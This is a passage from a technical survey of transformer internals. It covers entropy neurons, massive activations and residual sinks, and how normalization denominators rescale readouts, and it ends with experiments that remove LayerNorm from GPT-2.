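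Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens on Phi-2 as it answered multiple-choice questions, applying the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. Accuracy rose from layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26, but the calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 and then fell towards the end. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2 7B showed similar trends. Joshi and colleagues conclude that several upper layers, not only the neurons in the last MLP, adjust the model's confidence after its answer has settled.

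Readings from the middle layers are less reliable. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which reuses the confidence measure, notes that the top token in those layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. The main finding depends on the upper layers, so it should still hold.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the effective kernel by deleting the lowest 5, 10 or 15% of the unembedding's singular values. Accuracy hardly changed and calibration fluctuated slightly, which they interpreted as a small contribution from the kernel. But, like Hu and colleagues' truncation, this experiment leaves the normalization denominator unchanged. It puts a bound on the deleted directions' direct contribution to calibration but doesn't test their contribution through the scale.

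Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the stream that controls calibration. They took the changes to the stream in the last three layers, scaled each to length one and averaged them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the stream reduced Phi-2's calibration error without lowering its accuracy. The direction isn't confined to the effective kernel, which they take as a sign of a separate mechanism.

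Supporting that conclusion requires a run with the normalization scale frozen, because a vector with components both inside and outside the kernel changes both the numerator and the denominator, and either change could have made the model less overconfident. The drop in confidence over the last layers could also be partly a scale effect, if those layers write a growing share of the stream into directions that the unembedding barely reads. The direction found in Phi-2 did not transfer to Mistral or Llama-2, so it is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

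### Entropy neurons and copying from the prompt

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt. Each prompt states something false and then repeats the start of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy", recall "France" from training, or give another answer. They ablated entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and counted how often the type of answer changed.

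They selected neurons by low logit variance and high $q$, but dropped the requirement of a long output vector. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that met both conditions had relatively short output vectors. This contradicts the description of entropy neurons as high-norm, which came from GPT-2. It also makes measuring the scale effect more important, because a short vector needs a large activation to change the denominator much.

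Their effective kernels also call for some caution. They report placing the cut at a sharp drop in the spectrum, but in four of the five models the kernel covers the same proportion of the stream, 2.34%. That looks more like a fixed percentage than a drop located separately in each model.

Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages changed the type of between 0.1 and 1.0% of answers. The effect was larger than for 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, 98% in GPT-2, 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 91% in Mistral-7B, so the evidence is weaker for the last two models. Most of the shift towards copying came from prompts on which the model had originally given neither the copied nor the remembered answer. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of those answers switched to the copied one, but only 0.5% of the remembered answers did, compared with 0.9% under random ablations. The neurons seem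 to restrain copying in some models, but the results give little support to the idea that they protect remembered facts.

The scale also can't have caused these changes in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models use RMSNorm, and a last-layer neuron affects only the logits at its own token. The final denominator can't change the order of those logits, and Tighidet and colleagues always take the model's most probable token. Every changed answer must therefore come from the neurons' direct readout, which is small but not zero. In the three LayerNorm models, biases allow the scale to alter a close choice, and a run with the scale frozen would show how often it did.

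The size of that direct readout depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, setting the selected neurons to their average activations changed the type of 0.5% of answers, and setting them to their medians changed 0.1%. Raising each neuron to three standard deviations above its average, or to its highest observed value if that was lower, changed 99.5%. About ten neurons, chosen because they write into directions the unembedding barely reads, could therefore change the type of almost every answer without any contribution from the denominator.

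## How large-norm directions control the denominator

Entropy neurons usually change the normalization scale modestly, but at some tokens one or two coordinates of the residual stream are so large that they set the scale almost alone. Every readout at such a token then depends on the size of those coordinates, even if no later matrix reads them.

### Massive activations and residual sinks

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens, usually including the first. A residual sink is a fixed coordinate that is unusually large at almost every token. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for both in four open models, using the same inputs for each model.

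| Model | Addition to softmax attention | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Coordinates 1806 and 1423, above 1,000 at the first token | Coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Learned gate | None prominent (largest value 38.5) | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sink | None | Yes |

A single coordinate can be both a massive activation and a residual sink, like coordinate 1423 in the largest Qwen3 model, but the two have different causes. The gate in Qwen3-Next and the learned sink in GPT-OSS give attention heads another way to contribute nothing when no token is relevant. Both models still have residual sinks but no massive activations.

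A coordinate's share of the squared length, $x_j^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$, can be used to identify both massive activations and residual sinks. Across the tokens in a sample of text, a massive activation has a high maximum share and a low median, while a residual sink has a high median. For LayerNorm, the share is computed after centring. The share is more useful than the raw value because it determines the scale ratio directly.

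Averaging over tokens can hide whether a coordinate is large at a few tokens or at all of them. Qiu and colleagues rank coordinates by their mean absolute value over tokens, layers and inputs. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a coordinate that equals 10,000 at the first token and 1 elsewhere has a mean of about 11, the same as a coordinate that equals 11 everywhere.

The usual rule for identifying massive activations comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024). As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* states it, a value must exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* instead uses the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median. That ratio can mislead comparisons between training checkpoints. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model,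 it kept rising to about 400 after the largest coordinate had begun to shrink, because the median was falling faster.

A massive activation changes the denominator only at its own token, and it affects other tokens through that token's key and value. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations through the layers of several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early sublayers write the large value, the middle ones barely change it, and late ones cancel it by writing a value of opposite sign. In Llama-2 7B, sublayer 4 of 64 writes it and sublayer 62 cancels it, so little of it remains at the final normalization. A residual sink changes the denominator at almost every token, and if it lasts to the end of the network, it also affects the temperature of almost every prediction.

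### A worked example

Take a stream of 4,096 coordinates in which every coordinate equals 1 except one outlier of 1,000. Under RMSNorm,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{4{,}095 + 1{,}000^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 15.7.$$

Dividing by the scale shrinks the ordinary coordinates from 1 to 0.064 and the outlier to about 64. If the normalization layer then applies a gain of 0.004 to the outlier and 1 to everything else, the read-in matrices receive only 0.26 from the outlier.

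| Outlier in the stream | Scale | Each ordinary coordinate, as read | Outlier, as read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 31.3 | 0.032 | 0.26 |

Raising the outlier coordinate from 100 to 2,000 hardly changes the value the matrices receive from it, because no normalized coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d} = 64$ before the gain. The same increase cuts every other coordinate's value by a factor of 17. When the outlier is 1,000, its value after the gain is still four times that of any ordinary coordinate, but there are 4,095 ordinary coordinates, so the outlier contributes only 0.4% of the squared length that the matrices receive. Deleting the outlier before normalization would multiply the ordinary values by 15.7.

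An analyst who looked only at the folded weights would put this coordinate in the effective kernel, because its relative response would be about 0.004, far below every published threshold. Yet the coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the stream's squared length.

### Outlier-driven rescaling

The gain of 0.004 comes from a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters that Qiu and colleagues trained. Coordinate 304 became a residual sink in this model. Most gains in its normalization layers stayed near 1, but the gain on coordinate 304 was unusual in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. The near-zero gains in the final normalization of the Qwen models fit the same pattern.

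Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling. A large coordinate raises the denominator, which shrinks the other coordinates, and its small gain then removes most of its own contribution. They compare this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a head's attention but usually have short value vectors. A sink reduces the softmax weight on other tokens while adding little to the head's output.

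They also prove a bound on the length of the normalized output. Let $r = |x_j|/\lVert x\rVert$ for the outlier coordinate $j$, and suppose its gain is at most a fraction $\eta$ of the largest gain, $\gamma_{\max}$. Then, ignoring the small constant under the root,

$$\mathrm{rms}\bigl(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\bigr) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \eta^2 r^2}.$$

To see why, let $u$ be the unit vector $x$ divided by its length. The root mean square of the output equals the length of $\gamma \odot u$. The outlier adds at most $\eta^2\gamma_{\max}^2r^2$ to the square of that length, and the other coordinates together add at most $\gamma_{\max}^2(1-r^2)$. If $\eta$ is much smaller than 1, the bound falls as the outlier takes a larger share of the length of $x$. The printed proof divides by the root mean square instead of the length, but the result is correct.

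In the worked example, $r^2 = 0.996$ and $\eta = 0.004$, so the bound is 0.064. The output reaches this bound exactly, because all the other gains equal the maximum. When $\eta = 0$, $r^2$ is the kernel share $\kappa$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{1-\kappa}$, which also gives the scale ratio when an unread component is added to the stream.

The bound shows that a larger outlier can shrink the output, but not that this helps the model. To test that, Qiu and colleagues also trained models without large outliers.

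Later matrices do read massive activations, so deleting one changes the numerator as well as the denominator. In the 51-million-parameter model, the gain on the largest coordinate fell during training from about 1.0 to 0.69, which is still more than half the layer's median gain of about 1.25. This is consistent with what Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found for the read-in matrices.

### Training without the outliers

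The main comparisons use models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. The plain model reached a loss of 1.964, and its largest activation was 6,000. Adding a learned gate to attention lowered the loss to 1.957 and the largest activation to 2,800. The gate removes most massive activations but leaves residual sinks. Qiu and colleagues then tested four changes, each on one or both of these models.

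- Clipping caps every value in the residual stream at a threshold throughout training.
- Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization layer with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, applied to each coordinate separately, so there is no shared denominator.
- PreAffine multiplies the stream by a learned vector $\lambda_1$ before RMSNorm, which can enlarge a coordinate inside the normalization layer without enlarging it in the stream.
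- GatedNorm multiplies each coordinate of the RMSNorm output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from that same output.

| Change | Starting model | Largest activation | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 10 or 100 | Plain | – | Training diverged |
| Clip at 1,000 | Plain | 1,000 | +0.006 |
| Clip at 10 | Gated attention | 10 | +0.003 |
| Clip at 1,000 | Gated attention | 1,000 | +0.001 |
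| Dynamic Tanh | Plain | 73 | +0.259 |
| Dynamic Tanh | Gated attention | 32 | +0.084 |
| PreAffine | Gated attention | 640 | −0.003 |
| GatedNorm | Gated attention | 430 | −0.006 |

Qiu and colleagues report that Dynamic Tanh raises the loss by 0.259, although the losses they list, 2.216 and 1.964, differ by 0.252. Either figure is by far the largest increase in the table. When they added a gate after Dynamic Tanh, the gap to the matching RMSNorm model shrank from 0.084 to 0.018, so a gate can replace most of what the shared denominator contributes.

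Clipping is harder to interpret because a cap of 10 applies to every coordinate, so it can also cut large values that later matrices read. Each configuration also has only one reported loss, so differences of 0.001 to 0.003 could be ordinary variation between training runs. The plain model's divergence at caps of 10 and 100 is much stronger evidence, but that model had massive activations as well as residual sinks.

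PreAffine provides a more specific test. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, it removed the persistent large coordinate from the stream and lowered the largest activation from 1,960 to 988. The learned vector $\lambda_1$ reached 7.19 at coordinate 1326, where the ordinary gain was 0.06. It therefore multiplies this coordinate's contribution to the squared length by about 52, while the coordinate's overall multiplier in the numerator is only 0.43. The outlier has moved from the stream into the weights but has the same effect on the denominator. For a model with PreAffine, an analyst should compute kernel shares from $\lambda_1 \odot x$ instead of $x$.

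GatedNorm removes the need for an outlier even inside the normalization layer, where the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73. One version uses a single gate value per token, which multiplies all coordinates by the same factor, just as an unread coordinate does through the denominator. It reduced residual sinks about as much as using a separate gate for each coordinate, which supports the rescaling account. But its loss was close to the loss without GatedNorm, so most of the improvement from GatedNorm comes from treating coordinates differently, which an unread outlier cannot do.

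A change to the MLP gives similar evidence. Qiu and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with a version whose gate can't exceed 1. In the plain model, this reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with gated attention and GatedNorm, the same change lowered the loss by 0.003. The bounded gate seems to do harm mainly when the model has no other way to rescale.

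In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the average score over 11 benchmarks was 52.7 with gated attention alone, 53.0 with PreAffine and 54.8 with GatedNorm. Removing the outliers therefore need not reduce quality if something else does the rescaling.

### Deleting a massive activation and replacing it with its mean

In a 2024 paper, Mingjie Sun and co-authors changed massive activations in trained models. Setting them to zero ruined performance, while setting them to their average over many inputs made almost no difference. Both changes alter the same few numbers but affect the stream very differently.

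A massive activation has nearly the same value whatever the input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, tracked the first token's residual stream in Qwen3-4B on inputs from several tasks. After the layer where the massive activation appears, the stream's length and direction were nearly the same for every input and stayed stable through the middle layers. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so this can't simply result from a fixed first embedding. Sun and colleagues likewise found that in Llama-2 7B, the streams of different tokens with massive activations pointed in different directions before the early MLP and in almost the same direction after it.

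The mean is therefore close to the value it replaces. In the worked example, replacing 1,000 with a mean of 1,020 gives a scale ratio of 0.98, so the other readings fall by 2%. Replacing 1,000 with zero multiplies them by 15.7. In Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates hold about 99% of the first token's squared length at the end of training. If all three were set to zero, normalization would scale up the remaining coordinates about tenfold, and the read-in matrices would receive a vector pointing in a very different direction.

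The mean has to come from the tokens that have the massive activation, in the same layer. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 and the others are near zero, the mean over all tokens is about 1, and replacing the massive activation with that mean nearly deletes it.

Two facts explain why the value is so constant. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues show that this map turns the first token's stream towards a particular direction $t$. They also show that, for these tokens, the early MLP in Llama-2 7B behaves approximately like

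$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})_j \approx \lambda_j\,(t \cdot \tilde{x})^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized stream, $t$ has length one, and $\lambda_j$ is a constant that is very large for a few coordinates $j$. Since those coordinates share the same $t$, they grow together and keep nearly fixed ratios. The effect hardly depends on which token comes first. In Llama-2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce a massive activation in the first position.

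Shi and colleagues trace the growth in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, where they find that the gain before the MLP also contributes. The first token's residual stream in that layer is concentrated in coordinates with large gains, so the MLP's input has a larger norm for that token than for others.

### How a constant outlier acts like a parameter

After normalization, the first token's stream is almost a fixed vector $\bar{x}$, so its key is almost the fixed vector $W_K\bar{x}$. A query's score with that key depends only on the query, as if the model had a learned bias in place of the token. For many heads, this score makes the first token an attention sink. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters. GPT-OSS supports this description because it has an explicit learned sink that serves the same function, and it has no massive activations.

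A constant residual sink acts like a different kind of parameter. If one unread coordinate always has the value $B$ and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the rest of the stream, then

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2}{d} + \frac{B^2}{d} + \epsilon}.$$

The outlier in effect adds $B^2/d$ to $\epsilon$. In the worked example, this term is about 244, while $\epsilon$ is typically $10^{-6}$. The denominator is then nearly constant, so the layer no longer evens out differences in norm between token vectors. Doubling every ordinary coordinate raises each reading from 0.064 to 0.127, whereas without the outlier it would leave the output of RMSNorm unchanged.

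The outlier also makes other unread directions less important. A direction that holds 10% of the squared length of $x_{\text{rest}}$ holds only 0.04% of the whole stream's squared length. Removing that direction raises the readouts by 0.02%, whereas without the outlier it would raise them by 5%. A direction measured as negligible may therefore start to matter after an engineer removes the outlier, for example to make the model easier to store in low precision.

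Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model can adjust the length of its features by changing the size of the outlier. This requires the outlier's size to vary between tokens, which an analyst can measure. If it varies substantially while the rest of the stream keeps a similar length, replacing the outlier with its mean removes a signal, and the finding that this replacement is harmless for massive activations does not carry over.

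### Attention sinks in directions the unembedding barely reads

In Llama-2 13B, almost all of the massive activations lie in the lowest 5% of the unembedding's spectrum, the part whose removal did so much damage in Cancedda's experiments. Sun and colleagues later traced these activations to the same early MLP that writes the first token's large-norm vector.

Two further experiments show that the first token accounts for most of the damage. In one, Cancedda exchanged the components in the filtered directions between different texts at the same position. All texts begin with the same start token, which can't attend to anything later, so the exchange left the first token intact and disturbed all the later ones. Including the lowest 5% in the exchange did no special damage. In the other experiment, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and filtering out the lowest 5% again had a large effect.

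Filtering only the first token is stronger evidence than the exchange, which doesn't show that other tokens could lose these components altogether. A component from the same position in another text may have a similar length, and exchanging the two would then change the denominator much less than deletion would.

The damage is also visible in generated text. When Cancedda removed about 10% of the directions after layer 3, the model produced fragments such as "The EA, a GS, the E", possibly because heads that could no longer attend to the first token copied too much from other tokens. The text stayed coherent when Cancedda kept the lowest 5% of directions and removed the next 10 to 20%.

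All these experiments recompute the denominator, so they don't separate the effect of the scale from that of the direct readout. The key matrices read the first token's large vector directly, and losing the resulting key probably accounts for much of the damage. Freezing the normalization scale while filtering would show how much the changed denominator adds. The results cover only the Llama-2 family, and even within it the 70-billion-parameter model differs by building the vector in two steps, in layers 2 and 8.

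### Do models need massive activations?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that large outliers are useful, but say they did not investigate why training needs the rescaling. Sun and colleagues reach a different conclusion about massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads with an attention sink.

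| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

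Attention sinks can persist when massive activations shrink, and they can become rarer even when massive activations grow tenfold. Sun and colleagues therefore regard the link between the two as incidental. In their view, it results from pre-norm design, and the model uses it but does not need it.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layer where the first token's largest coordinate jumps (the massive activation) with the layer where attention to that token jumps (the attention sink). The massive activation appeared two layers before the attention sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This order is consistent with massive activations helping to create attention sinks in these models, even though other models create them differently.

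Qiu and colleagues found a large drop in performance with Dynamic Tanh, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who found none. Learning rates may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their RMSNorm model at a learning rate of 0.0043, but their plain Dynamic Tanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used a base rate of 0.0003. A shared denominator may matter mainly because it allows faster training, which is compatible with both results.

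Clipping removes large values from a model that has no substitute for them, whereas adding a gate or an extra normalization layer gives the model another way to perform the same function. The redesigned variants show that a suitable architecture doesn't need massive activations, but they don't explain why standard models learn them so reliably or how the Dynamic Tanh model forms attention sinks without them. For most variants, both groups report only the largest activation, which doesn't distinguish massive activations from residual sinks.

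*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested one version of the idea that massive activations are a side effect of the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, every layer can overwrite the shared residual stream, so a model might use huge values to protect information it needs later. The paper split the stream into two parts. Sublayers could freely change one part but only add to the other, which was the only part the unembedding read. Massive activations still appeared, so the lack of protected storage is probably not their cause. The experiment doesn't rule out that they are a side effect of normalization.

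### Large activations and gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the cause in the backward pass, in which training computes how each weight should change. The output of an attention head at token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the value vector. The gradient for a value vector is therefore

$$\nabla_{v_j}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\,g_i,$$

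where $g_i$ is the gradient at the output for token $i$. If thousands of later tokens attend strongly to the first, its value vector collects gradients from all of them. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink. Across the models they examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

The normalization denominator weakens this gradient as it passes back to the stream. The derivative of RMSNorm contains a factor of $1/s(x)$, so RMSNorm multiplies the gradient's norm by at most $\gamma_{\max}/s(x)$. In the worked example, the outlier reduces this bound by a factor of 15.7. On this account, massive activations appear because they limit the gradient at the first token.

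To test this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + C)$, with a learned constant $C$ for each head. Attention sinks usually have short value vectors, so this factor reduces their gradients most. In a 300-million-parameter model, the median gradient ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6. Massive activations became much smaller, but attention sinks remained.

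That change also shortens the values in the forward pass, so Chen and colleagues trained a second version that altered only the gradients. It again suppressed massive activations and kept substantial attention sinks. This experiment is the most informative about the origin of massive activations. It left the forward computation unchanged, so usefulness in the forward pass alone can't explain why they shrank.

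Training adjusts weights to lower the loss, and a smaller gradient doesn't by itself mean a lower loss, so the gradient explanation still needs a process that would make large activations grow. It also concerns only the few tokens that attract attention, so it doesn't explain residual sinks at ordinary tokens. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss only on later positions, attention sinks became rarer but massive activations grew tenfold, which is hard to explain if gradients at attention sinks are the only cause. Chen and colleagues studied only dense Llama-like models and don't rule out effects of the data, the optimizer or numerical precision.

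### What limits their size

The gradient account explains why activations are large but not why they stop growing. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes the limit to weight decay. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size, which strengthens small but persistent gradients. For the weights that write the largest coordinates, the raw gradients were far too weak to offset the decay, but the rescaled gradients were strong enough.

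When training resumed from a checkpoint near the peak, the median size of the activations kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across training runs with different decay coefficients $\lambda$, peak massive activations were roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling $\lambda$ roughly halves the peak. Sun and colleagues also found that switching off weight decay in their 7-billion-parameter model raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, with slightly worse perplexity.

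The balance between AdamW and weight decay explains the rise and the peak, but not the later decline. The weights that write the largest coordinate were still growing during the decline, and the paper doesn't explain why they produced smaller activations. It also doesn't explain why some large coordinates persist while others of similar size collapse. The experiments that changed training used small models, mainly the one with 51 million parameters.

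In the same paper, deleting any one large coordinate changed the first token's gradient almost exactly in inverse proportion to the token's root mean square. The gradient therefore depends on the combined scale of the coordinates, and the largest one has no special role. In the small model tested, deleting the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

Testing large coordinates one at a time can miss their joint effect. If three equal coordinates hold 99% of the squared length, removing one raises the other readings by 22%, but removing all three multiplies them by ten. Partway through Pythia-410M's training, removing a single large coordinate lowered attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08.

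A list of large coordinates from one training run may not apply to another. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed shared no top-three coordinate. Within one run of the 51-million-parameter model, the top three were the same across ten unrelated texts. An analyst therefore needs to find these coordinates separately for each trained model, but a small sample of text may be enough.

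## Deciding whether the effect is small enough to ignore

Removing an unread direction nearly always changes the output a little, so an analyst has to decide how much change is acceptable. It is best to choose this tolerance before measuring, to avoid picking one just because the direction meets it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports losses of 2.66 nats per token for GPT-2 Large and 2.56 for GPT-2 XL on the same web text, so a tolerance of 0.01 nats is about a tenth of the difference between those two models.

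### From a tolerance to a kernel share

At the final normalization, a tolerance translates directly into a limit on the kernel share. Let $\tau$ be the largest acceptable KL divergence. The earlier approximation for the divergence then limits the scale ratio to

$$|1-c| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\mathrm{Var}_p(z)}}.$$

If the analyst removes the whole kernel component, its share must satisfy

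$$\kappa \le 1 - \frac{1}{(1+\delta)^2} \approx 2\delta.$$

The limit varies between predictions because the variance of the logits does.

| Prediction | Logit variance | Largest share for 0.01 nats | Largest share for 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 | 0.63 | 28% | 10% |
| One token at 50%, the rest spread evenly over 50 tokens | 3.8 | 13% | 4.4% |
| One token at 50%, the rest spread evenly over 50,000 tokens | 29 | 5% | 1.6% |

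The last row is close to the worst case, because no prediction over a vocabulary of that size can have a logit variance much above 30. Therefore, in a model without biases, removing a component with a share below 5% at the final normalization changes any prediction by at most about 0.01 nats. An analyst who has stored the logits can multiply them by $c$ and compute the exact divergence at each token without running the model again.

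Limiting the loss at individual tokens is much stricter than limiting the divergence, because the loss changes in proportion to $1-c$ rather than to its square. In the three-token example, removing a component with a 28% share keeps the divergence within 0.01 nats, but removing a share of only 0.5% raises the loss by 0.01 nats if the least likely token is correct. Such increases are partly offset by decreases at other tokens, so it usually makes more sense to limit the divergence or the average loss.

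Removing several directions together can have too large an effect to ignore, even if removing any one of them does not, because the shares of perpendicular directions add up. For the prediction in the second row, removing one direction with a 5% share causes a divergence of 0.0013 nats, while removing five such directions causes 0.045 nats, about 35 times as much.

These limits do not apply at earlier normalization layers, where attention and the MLPs respond to the change of scale. For a direction in the middle of a model, kernel shares show only where the scale changes most. The analyst therefore has to run the model with the direction removed and the denominators recomputed, and compare the measured divergence with the tolerance. If the direction lies only in an effective kernel, this divergence also includes the effect of the direct readout, and the total has to be within the tolerance.

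### Checking the distribution over tokens

An average divergence of 0.001 nats could mean a change of 0.001 nats at every token, or a change of 1 nat at one token in 1,000. A useful tolerance therefore has two parts, such as an average below 0.001 nats and no more than one token in 1,000 above 0.01 nats.

To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one token in 1,000 exceeds the limit, an analyst needs about 3,000 independent tokens, none of which exceeds it. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the sample should come from many texts. It should also include any code or tables the model will handle in use. Results for the first token should go in a separate row, because its scale often behaves differently from that of other tokens.

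### Constant and varying changes of scale

Some directions fail the test only because removing them multiplies the readouts by nearly the same factor in every context. If that factor is always 1.41, multiplying the layer's gain by 0.71 restores the original readouts. This adjustment can't correct the part of the scale change that varies with context.

Let $c_t$ be the scale ratio at token $t$. The fixed factor $m$ that minimizes the average of $(1-mc_t)^2$ is

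$$m = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(c_t)}{\mathrm{mean}(c_t^2)}.$$

After the correction, the ratio at each token is $mc_t$, and the analyst applies the tolerance to that ratio instead of $c_t$.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, use the same least-squares idea to replace the denominator altogether. For RMSNorm, their best constant in place of $1/s(x)$ is

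$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\gamma\odot x\rVert^2 / s(x)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\gamma\odot x\rVert^2\bigr]}.$$

The fitted constant is an average of $1/s(x)$ that weights each vector by its squared length. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others after the gain is applied, it has about ten times the weight of 1,000 ordinary tokens combined. The constant then suits the first token and almost no other, so it makes sense to fit it without that token.

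The next table applies the test to three directions at the final normalization, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats. Each direction has one kernel share at half of the tokens and a different one at the other half. In every prediction, one token has a probability of 50% and the rest is spread over 50 others.

| Direction | Kernel share | $c$ when removed | Divergence | Divergence with the gain corrected |
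|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% or 3% | 1.005 or 1.015 | 0.00005 or 0.0005 | 0.00005 or 0.00005 |
| B | 48% or 52% | 1.39 or 1.44 | 0.26 or 0.34 | 0.0008 or 0.0007 |
| C | 10% or 50% | 1.05 or 1.41 | 0.006 or 0.30 | 0.050 or 0.028 |

Direction A passes without any correction. Direction B fails badly if the analyst only deletes it, but passes with a new gain. Direction C fails either way, and correcting the gain raises the error on half of its tokens from below the tolerance to well above it. The length of C's component differs between contexts and affects the output through the normalization denominator, so no single correction factor suits both groups of tokens.

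If more normalization layers follow, each needs its own factor, because the direction's share changes with depth.

### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed scale

The most ambitious test of a constant scale replaced every denominator in GPT-2, not just the contribution of one direction. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Khara and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm with

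$$\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\bar{s}} + b,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average denominator over the tokens in a training batch. The mean subtraction, gain and bias stay in place. With a constant denominator, the whole layer folds into the next weight matrix.

Replacing all the normalization layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data. They started with the normalization before each MLP, from the first block to the last. They then did the same for the inputs to the queries and keys, then for the inputs to the values, and removed the final normalization last. In GPT-2 Small, they made these removals between steps 20 and 104 of 300, with about 524,000 tokens per step.

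An extra term in the training loss penalized differences between each token's final denominator and the average. The average left out the first token and end-of-text tokens, which have unusually large denominators in GPT-2. This term trained the models to make their denominators more uniform, so that a constant could replace them more easily.

As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned the same models for just as long but kept LayerNorm and left out the extra term. The losses below are for text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

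| Model | Control | Without LayerNorm | Difference | Difference on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.065 | +0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.063 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.009 | +0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.017 | +0.025 |

The paper reports larger differences for the filtered Pile because it compares each model with the better of two baselines, and on that dataset the original model beats the control. The control is better for isolating the effect of removing LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

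On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 sequences cause the high average, and the median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. The failures begin at tabs, form feeds or unusual line breaks that the fine-tuning data did not contain, and the loss on a single token reaches about 5 million nats. With a fixed scale, an unusually long vector entering the unembedding produces unusually large logits. LayerNorm would make such a loss impossible because it limits the vector's length.

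A random sample of 1,000 of these sequences would contain none of the three failures about 73% of the time. An analyst who tested such a sample would probably conclude that the model works as well as the control.

### Attribution and entropy neurons without LayerNorm

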